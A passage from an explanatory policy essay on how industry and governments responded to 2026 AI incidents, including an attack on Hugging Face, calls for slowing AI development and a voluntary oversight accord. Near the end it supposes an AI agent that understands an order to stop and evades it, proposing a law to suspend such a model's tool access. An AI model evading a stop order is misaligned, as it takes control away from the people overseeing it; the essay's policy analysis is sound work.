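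Dario Amodei called for a more general slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment. Coordination on pace is much harder, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its competitors.

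### What governments did

Officials responded at first by seeking information. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that a US House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Campaigners asked the White House and Congress for a federal investigation. The institute also wanted standard forms for disclosing incidents, because each organisation had revealed a different amount of detail.

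President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in late September, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*). Days later, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company can still skip a precaution when its own share of the loss is too small to justify taking it.

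Trump hasn't necessarily misread the incidents. Someone could accept all the evidence and still reject a slowdown if they think it would remove very little risk, perhaps because other countries would carry on. The formula requires estimates of both the size of the risk and how much of it the measure would remove. But this argument doesn't count against enforceable rules on isolation, monitoring and disclosure, which are far less burdensome and don't require anyone to stop development.

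### Would people heed a stronger warning?

An event is likely to change policy only if it comes in time, people notice it and attribute it to AI, and it surprises them. They also have to favour restraint in response, and somebody needs to have a workable policy ready. Even an event that does enormous harm may not meet all of these conditions.

Earlier cyberattacks show that the response to an incident depends more on the disruption people can see than on how deeply the attackers penetrated. In 2015 attackers cut the power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for several hours, but this made little lasting impression outside the security field. In 2021 criminals attacked the business systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down as a precaution, drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved.

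The Hugging Face attack was unusually easy to attribute to AI because both companies said what had happened. It surprised even some of the people who investigated it. But it disrupted very few lives, and people tend to discount a near miss that leaves no visible damage. If many more incidents follow, the public may also come to see them as normal.

The attack is a reason for restraint, but a company could also reasonably conclude that it needs more AI to protect itself. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Hugging Face relied substantially on its own AI-based defences to detect the intruders. Adding more AI may be sensible for each company, but it also increases the number of powerful agents that everyone has to control.

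A much larger disaster might overcome these obstacles, but it might also leave governments too busy with the damage to deal with its cause. The reaction to the events of 2026 suggests that developers will respond quickly to failures of their own agents, but governments may not impose binding limits without either visible harm or a ready-made policy.

Legislators could prepare a law that applies if outside testers confirm that an AI agent understood an order to stop and evaded it. The law could require the developer to suspend the model's access to tools, including inside the company, until the model passed new tests run by someone other than the developer. Sceptics who think this will never happen should expect the law to place little burden on developers.
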